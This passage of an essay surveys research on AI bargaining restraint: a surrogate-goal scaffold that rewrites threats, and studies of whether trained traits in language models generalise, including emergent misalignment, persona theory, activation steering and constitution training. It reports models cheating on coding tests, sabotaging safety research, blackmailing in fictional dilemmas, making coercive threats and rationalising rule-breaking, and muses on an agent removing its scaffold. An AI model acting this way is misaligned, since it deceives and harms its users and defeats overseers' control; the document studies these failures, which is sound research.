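In one example in the translation prompt, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000. A fourth method uses the same scaffold, but the translating is done by a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned for the task on 71 of the scenarios.

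### Why the scaffold is nearly a module

Suppose a model gives in to a real threat with probability *q* and never gives in to bonfire threats. If the detector catches a fraction *D* of surrogate threats and the translations are perfect, the model inside the scaffold will give in to the matching surrogate threat with probability *D* × *q*. With a detector that catches 90%, a model that gives in to the real threat 40% of the time will give in to the bonfire threat 36% of the time, and a model that gives in to the real threat 10% of the time will give in to the bonfire threat 9% of the time. With a perfect detector, the two probabilities are equal for any *q*.

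The scaffold works even if nobody knows *q*, because it consults the model's disposition when a threat arrives, much as a sorting routine calls its comparison function, and never stores a description of it. A developer could therefore put the same scaffold around a model whose concessions no one understands. If the developer later made that model tougher against real threats, it would also become tougher against bonfires. Fine-tuning instead puts a copy of the old behaviour into the network, and that copy might not change when the model's response to real threats does.

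The scaffold also doesn't need to get an agent to pay to stop a harmless burning, because the model that makes the decision isn't told about the bonfire. It is told instead that ScamCo is about to spread rumours, and it decides whether stopping them is worth the money.

This solution depends on the model not knowing that the threats it reads have been rewritten, which was easy to ensure when it only had to read a short text and answer. A model that runs David's restaurant for months might come across ScamCo's original letter, or notice that the threats it reads don't match what people later do. It would then need another reason to keep paying, such as the updateless policy discussed earlier.

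### How well each method worked

Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to real threats most closely, and the scaffold came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. The side effects favoured the scaffold:

| Measure | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Much worse | Best | Close second |
| Responses to ordinary threats | Changed noticeably | Almost no change | Almost no change |
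| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good across models |
| Burning money without a threat | Changed by a bit over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning | Changed by about 9% | Changed by 1–5% |
| Capability tests | Much worse for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Stated views | Small changes | Little or no change | No change |

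The comparison between fine-tuning and the scaffold is imperfect because GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers fine-tuned, was also the one on which the scaffold worked worst. It refused to translate so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Its safety training may have caused these refusals, since the translation step asks the model to write a realistic threat. If so, a disposition the model acquired in training interfered with attaching the bargaining rule.

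The fourth row of the table comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. The researchers made some of the scenarios deliberately confusing, for instance by having a bush fire "threaten" a house full of cash. They measured how much each method changed the model's probability of acting to save the money.

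An agent with a broad aversion to burnt money would fail this test because it would campaign against the performance artists. The simple prompt told models to ignore the surrogate goal in such cases, yet it changed their behaviour by more than 10% when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues thought a change of that size would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Letting the models write out their reasoning roughly halved the change. The 9% figure for fine-tuning comes from models that were also given the simple prompt, so the training may not account for all of it.

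The researchers tested capability on samples from two standard benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and MATH for mathematics, and on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. Claude's scores seemed to drop mostly because it refused more questions, so the prompt probably hadn't made it less capable. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

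To test stated views, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with statements typical of various personas, such as a Machiavellian one or one that wants to cooperate with other AIs. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers could use only 197 of the 2,200 statements they sampled, those that got an answer from every combination of model and method. Forty-five of the 197 were about deferring to experts, and only nine were about Machiavellianism. The test could have detected a large change in a model's outlook, but it provides little evidence about any one trait that matters for bargaining.

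### Where the test was easy

Fine-tuning can look effective if the test resembles the training, so the researchers also ran a harder version. In every training scenario, the real threat would be immoral to carry out, such as spreading falsehoods or injuring someone. In every test scenario, carrying out the real threat would do only economic harm. This tests whether a model has learned something more general than how to respond to one kind of threat. But the shift is modest, since GPT-4 wrote both groups of scenarios and the surrogate threat was always to burn money. A model could pass and still fail to recognise a different surrogate threat, such as deleting a worthless file or sinking an empty boat.

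The models are also old, with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. Current models would probably detect and translate threats more accurately, which should bring the scaffold closer to a perfect match. They might also be more likely to realise that someone had rewritten the text they were reading.

As another simplification, the models had only two possible answers, to give in or not. This excluded responses, such as running positive ads, that have no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money.

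The scenarios also made translation easier. David already knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours, and the text mentions this before any threat arrives, so a translator can copy it. If a stranger threatened to burn money, the translator would have to work out the worst the stranger could do to David with that money, as a surrogate goal function must. The scaffold still needs a world model, but it confines that need to the translation step.

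The threats in the experiment were fixed texts, and nobody was trying to extort anything. The results therefore don't show that a threatener would threaten to burn money rather than to spread rumours, and getting it to do so is the purpose of a surrogate goal. The reported results also exclude the versions in which the threatener is subtle or aggressive, or argues that burning money is important. For more complex settings, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a better measure would be to let other agents make threats and compare how much they can extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones.

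The experiment's largest gap is that it varied how readily models conceded but not their final goals. Every model had the same instruction to work solely for its user, and part of its willingness to give in came from the same prompt. A follow-up could give the same model a range of goals, including a taste for gambling or a wish to see the threatener suffer, and measure whether the match holds. The scaffold works for any *q*, so it should do well as long as the translator finds the right threat.

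It is harder to tell whether an agent would leave the scaffold in place, because the scaffold sits outside the network and none of these models had a chance to remove it. For an agent that is spiteful towards ScamCo, the best outcome is to refuse to pay and have ScamCo burn $10,000, which leaves ScamCo poorer and David unharmed. The scaffold would make the agent pay to prevent the burning. The agent would therefore have a reason to remove the scaffold, unless it expected ScamCo to go back to spreading rumours and cared enough about David to mind.

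### Whether models would leave the option open

An AI could also lose the benefits of a surrogate goal by committing to a demand before it has considered any safer arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for this with evaluations of "SPI-incompatible" behaviour, meaning behaviour that unwisely rules out safe Pareto improvements. For example, a model helping a government in a territorial dispute might fail such a test if it drafted an irrevocable ultimatum without mentioning less rigid alternatives, even if the government had asked for the ultimatum.

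Other planned tests concern understanding. A model might read a definition of an SPI and then misidentify one, or reject a good SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives. It might also be too confident about theoretical questions that experts still dispute, or make a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information despite having plenty of time. The researchers want to begin with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then to simulated diplomacy. They also want to see whether reading about SPIs is enough to improve a model's behaviour.

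These evaluations look for clear mistakes instead of scoring a model's general style of bargaining. The Center worries that broad corrections could backfire, for example by making models delay commitments that an SPI needs. It also expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from today's. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) is a guide to carrying out this plan, including which behavior and reasoning should count as unambiguously bad.

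By mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first evaluations, which examined how willing models were to make commitments that lock out SPIs. It was also building a benchmark to test how well models understand and reason about SPIs, though it had very few people for the work.

In the agenda that launched this work, DiGiovanni reported from informal experience that the models of early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. That needn't matter for a scaffold, which can give a model a surrogate goal without the model understanding why. It matters much more for an AI that chooses its own commitments or designs its successor, because it might discard a surrogate goal that served its final goals well if it misunderstood what the surrogate was for.

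## Whether trained traits in language models come apart

The scaffold in the surrogate-goal experiment sits outside the network, so an engineer who removes it gets the old model back. Restraint that developers train into a network isn't separate in this way, because training adjusts the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior. Training a model to bargain differently could also change how it writes code or treats customers, or it could change almost nothing except its answers to questions that resemble the training questions.

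For a bargaining disposition to work as a modular add-on, the restraint a model learns in disputes over 100 units has to carry over to disputes about territory or computing time, and the training has to leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Lessons that spread

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

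In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples stayed aligned, so the misalignment in the main experiment must have come from what the code implied about its writer.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) builds a theory on results like this. A network first learns to predict text, and to predict dialogue and fiction well it has to simulate the characters in them, which Anthropic calls personas. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant. Training the Assistant to cheat on coding tasks makes the network more likely to give it the other traits of someone who would cheat. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic remedied this by explicitly asking for the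 cheating during training, because a character who cheats on request needn't be malicious. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

On this theory, training a model to follow a bargaining rule can also give it a whole character. Suppose developers train a model to refuse every demand that comes with a threat. A principled character would refuse these demands but still accept a fair offer. A stubborn or vengeful character would also refuse them, but might reject fair offers too. The developers would therefore have to think about much more than the rule, and show the refusals in a way that favours the character they want.

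In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads too. They generated realistic conversations designed to exercise fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve domains such as law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

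The first model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, all of the 5% came from conversations about health. The resulting model beat its comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain was 11.3 points. Its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a test of whether models cheat when a coding task is impossible, where a higher score means less cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the mixed-domain conversations but rewarded it only for being generally helpful. It made no significant gains on any of ten representative evaluations, so the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from the subjects of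 the conversations.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve a model's whole character, but less so for someone who wants to change one trait and leave the rest alone. If rewarding good conduct in medical conversations makes a model cheat less at coding, it may also change how hard the model bargains, though none of these tests was designed to measure that.

### Correlated traits and inseparable ones

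If one underlying character produced all of a model's behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by ranking OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on each test and measuring the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average over all pairs of tests was 0.107, which is small but more than chance would produce. If scores followed a bell curve, a model in the top half on one test would be in the top half on another about 54% of the time.

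The researchers also looked for the single combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. This suggests that scores on the different tests are somewhat related, but the combination leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A correlation between two traits across models can overstate or understate how closely the traits are linked. If a company adds better honesty data and better fairness data to the same release, honesty and fairness will rise together, even though the company could have changed either one alone. Two traits could also be tightly linked inside a network while their test scores hardly correlate, because the tests are noisy or because nearly every model passes one of them.

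Spite raises the same issue in people. In *The Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) found that spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism in a sample of 1,261 people. They suggest that all these traits are forms of one general tendency to pursue one's own interests while ignoring, accepting or enjoying harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so.

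These correlations are far higher than the ones between alignment tests, but exceptions are still common. If both traits follow bell curves, about a quarter of people with above-average psychopathy have below-average spite. The correlations also compare different people at one time, so they don't show whether someone who became less psychopathic would become less spiteful.

Language models may have picked up the same cluster of traits from human writing. The traits could be even more strongly correlated in models, since fictional villains are often both spiteful and cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on malevolent traits treats a persona as a collection of correlated tendencies. If the cluster exists in models, developers could reduce spite without training on it, by making a model less cruel in general. They could also increase spite by accident when they train a model to be ruthless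 in business.

Finding one method that changes a trait without changing another is enough to show that the two are separable, even if they are correlated. Failed attempts to separate them might only mean that nobody has found the right method. The control experiment with the security class separated two such traits, since the model learned to write insecure code without becoming malicious.

Earlier training also seems to affect how far a lesson spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through the beneficial training and one from before any of that reinforcement learning. Both got much worse at health questions, by 0.31 and 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But on a general test of misalignment, the first fell by only 0.08 points, while the second fell by 0.36. The second model hadn't received an equal amount of ordinary training,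 so it's possible that any large amount of reinforcement learning would have limited the spread.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can change one tendency at a time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy, without making the model less capable. For each of ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the problem, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used and to longer audits. These results separate a failure from a model's general ability, but a bargaining trait would also have to be separable from related traits, so a similar study of spite would need to track cruelty, stubbornness and generosity as well.

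### Lessons that stay where they were taught

Anthropic also ran into the opposite problem when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Training Claude on similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation worked surprisingly badly until the researchers changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values.

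| What the model trained on | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
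| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 3 million | 19% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test produced the low scores in the middle of the table, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The advice conversations looked nothing like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only advised them. The model trained on these conversations also did best in the audit.

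A trained trait can also depend on the setting, or even on a name. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't carry over reliably when the model was using tools on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about its constitution, a model could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

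If a company trains restraint into Claude and then deploys several copies of the model as negotiators with names like "Procurement Agent 7", the copies might lose some of that restraint.

Fixes for emergent misalignment may be narrow too. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, describes three that he tried. He diluted the bad data with good data, corrected the model afterwards, and supplied an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. According to the summary, the models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the original training. Anthropic's remedy of asking for the cheating also supplies an innocent explanation, so it may leave some misalignment too.

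Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the OpenAI results, because a model can gain an average of 9 points across dozens of tests and still behave as before in many situations.

A bargaining disposition added by training can cause different problems depending on whether it generalizes too narrowly or too broadly. Suppose developers train a model to offer an even split in written disputes over 100 units. If the disposition generalizes too narrowly, the model may still demand 90 when it controls a fleet of drones, and the developers may not find out until it does. If it generalizes too broadly, it may have side effects that testers can catch only where they look for them. For example, the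 model may give away half of its user's savings in a salary negotiation, or stop reporting fraud because it has become reluctant to confront anyone.

Making a trained trait carry over to new situations may also make it harder to train separately from other traits. The methods that generalized best in Anthropic's experiments taught Claude why some actions are better than others, or gave it a fuller picture of the character it was supposed to have. They generalized better than plain examples, apparently because they changed more of the model. A developer who wants restraint to hold in a war that nobody has simulated may therefore have to shape the AI's values as well.

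### Steering how models share and cooperate

Several experiments have used activation steering to test traits closer to bargaining. This method changes a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Researchers can compare the activations in two contrasting situations, such as generous and selfish choices, and extract a direction that separates them. They then push the activations along that direction as the model runs and see how its behavior changes.

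*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a steering direction from the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and applied it unchanged to other games. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner, who may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards altruism and 2.8% when steered away from it. Contributions to a shared pot in a public goods game also rose and fell with the steering, which had a similar effect in both roles of the Ultimatum Game.

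The trait that carried over from one game to another here was probably how much the model cares about the other player, rather than a bargaining rule. The steering direction came from the Dictator Game, where the recipient can't refuse, threaten or retaliate, so a player has no strategic reason to give anything away. Steering along that direction changed how the model played when the other player did have a say. This fits the view that bargaining follows from values, at least in the steered model.

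A direction for cooperation travelled less well. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found one that controls how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stronger the push, the more likely the model was to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.93. The researchers then tried the same direction in three other games:

- In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. The push that increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the model choose the hare more often. The correlation with choosing the stag was −0.82.
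- In the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky, moderate pushes had almost no effect (correlations of at most 0.14 in either direction). Only very strong ones shifted the choice.
- In Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the direction gave no control at all.

So this did not control cooperativeness in general. Of these games, the Battle of the Sexes is the most like bargaining, because both players want to agree but prefer different agreements. The small learning agents that Stastny and colleagues trained also struggled most with games of this kind.

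Steering one trait can also disturb another that seems unrelated, or even opposed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models personalities in different ways and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. When the researchers described a conscientious and agreeable persona to Llama-3.1-8B in a prompt, the model complied about 4% of the time. When they steered its activations to produce an equally strong version of the same persona, it complied about 82% of the time. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from the direction for refusing. Two other model families didn't show the problem, and steering them had only modest effects. A developer who wanted an agreeable negotiator could therefore find the method safe in one model, then use it on another and make that model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

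Training a model for another purpose can change how much it cooperates. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less in public goods games than ordinary models, and that many of their failures to cooperate came with reasoning about self-interest. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies of moral training in which ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but could make them easier for selfish opponents to exploit.

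Skill at competitive games seems to be much more independent of cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that leading models play competitive games in similar ways, while their cooperation differs by a factor of 48. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money in the Ultimatum Game. In a game where two players each demand a share and get nothing if the demands are incompatible, they demanded only 32% to 41%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more. Developers can evidently build strategically competent models with quite different amounts of restraint, though companies also differ in much else that they teach their models.

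### Changing the goal while watching the restraint

In the experiments so far, researchers change a disposition and look for side effects. To find out whether a disposition depends on a goal, they need to change the goal and see whether the disposition remains.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested different models in the role of an AI agent trying to get another agent to approve something. Some models never made a conditional threat, while others made one in nearly every conversation. So the task of winning approval doesn't determine whether an agent will use coercion. But the models may also have differed in what they cared about besides the task, or in what they thought a threat would achieve.

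The same experiments show that concessions are hard to measure. When the second agent rejected a request after a threat, it called out the coercion 80% of the time and said the threat had no bearing on its decision 77% of the time. It also gave 943 approvals after threats. It never gave the threat as a reason in those messages, and almost all of the approvals came either in its first reply or after the first agent had also argued on the merits. The second agent may have been persuaded, or it may have given in to the threat and offered a more respectable explanation.

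*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) came closer to changing the goal by fine-tuning GPT-4o into a "rational" agent and a "moral" one, based on different utility functions. In the Ultimatum Game, both always proposed an equal split, and they accepted offers at similar rates (56% for the rational agent and 49% for the moral one). Someone who saw only this game might conclude that fairness was independent of the agents' preferences.

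The rational agent's offers were consistent with its beliefs about the other player. An agent that expects the other side to reject a low offer will propose an equal split out of self-interest. If it believed the other side would accept anything, it would have a reason to offer less, while an agent that valued fairness would not. To distinguish self-interest from valuing fairness, researchers would have to change the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences.

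Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions that had the same five rules but differed in the reason, if any, for following them. The model was to avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. One constitution gave no reason for the rules. Another told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about favouring America. For example, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

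The training on motives seemed to work. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Yet all three behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability, which gives some support to the idea that a rule can be attached to different motives without changing its effect on behavior.

This is weak support because all three motives recommended the same rules. The motive and the rule conflict in the difficult case, where America would gain from a lie or an attack. Earlier work by Li and colleagues, which trained models on documents about the models' values, suggests that reasons can matter. Models that had learned the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

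Khursheed and colleagues then gave the models further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Their earlier training on the constitution slowed the rule-breaking in one setting but didn't prevent it in either. By the end, the models broke the rule against harm nearly as often as a model that had never learned the constitution. But before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply to the case, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. Similarly, an AI under pressure to win might keep a rule against striking first but decide that disabling a rival's power supply isn't a strike.

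A direct test would compare a model with and without restraint training under several goals. The model could play the same disputes with instructions to collect as many units as possible, to finish ahead of its rival, or to make its rival fail. Suppose training cuts the rate of threats from 40% to 10% when the model is told to collect units, but only from 80% to 75% when it is told to make its rival fail. The restraint would then depend heavily on the goal. If the rate fell by a similar proportion under every goal, restraint would look much more independent of the goal. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment like this on bargaining, though they could run one with little more than the tools they already use.

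### A character and a final goal

Even that experiment would change only a goal the model had been told to pursue. A goal in a prompt resembles an assignment at work. Someone can negotiate hard for an employer without caring about the company, so how a model pursues an assigned goal may be weak evidence of how it would pursue a goal of its own.

It's also unclear whether a language model has final goals apart from its character. Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but leaves open whether later training also gives the network goals beyond producing plausible text. According to Qureshi's summary, Evans guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in today's models works through personas, with no alien agent underneath. He thinks reward hacking may be an exception, since it could come from a drive to score well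 that isn't fully part of the Assistant's character.

If the network has no aims beyond those of the Assistant character, the AI's values and its restraint are both traits of one persona, and the evidence on how traits occur together applies to them directly. If the network also has aims of its own, the restraint might belong only to the role, just as an actor who plays a pacifist can be violent offstage. Tests of the Assistant's restraint would then reveal little about what the network would do once the role no longer served its aims.

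The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that a perfectly rational utility maximiser's behaviour would follow entirely from its utility function, beliefs and decision theory, leaving no room for a separate personality. In a reply included in the post, Raymond Douglas points out that real AIs will have too little computing power to work out every consequence of every action, so an AI's best move now depends on how it expects itself to act later. It may therefore keep relying on something like a persona as a store of ready-made strategies, even if its goal is alien.

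Such habits would allow some restraint that doesn't follow from the goal. They would be most useful in fast or confusing disputes, where the AI has no time to calculate, but an AI with months to plan a war could check whether the habit still served its goal.

Anthropic warns that models may become less like personas as post-training grows longer and more intensive, as it did in 2025. It may also become harder to tell when this happens. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When such a model makes a concession, its written reasoning may no longer show whether the model was being kind, following a rule or waiting for a better moment to attack.
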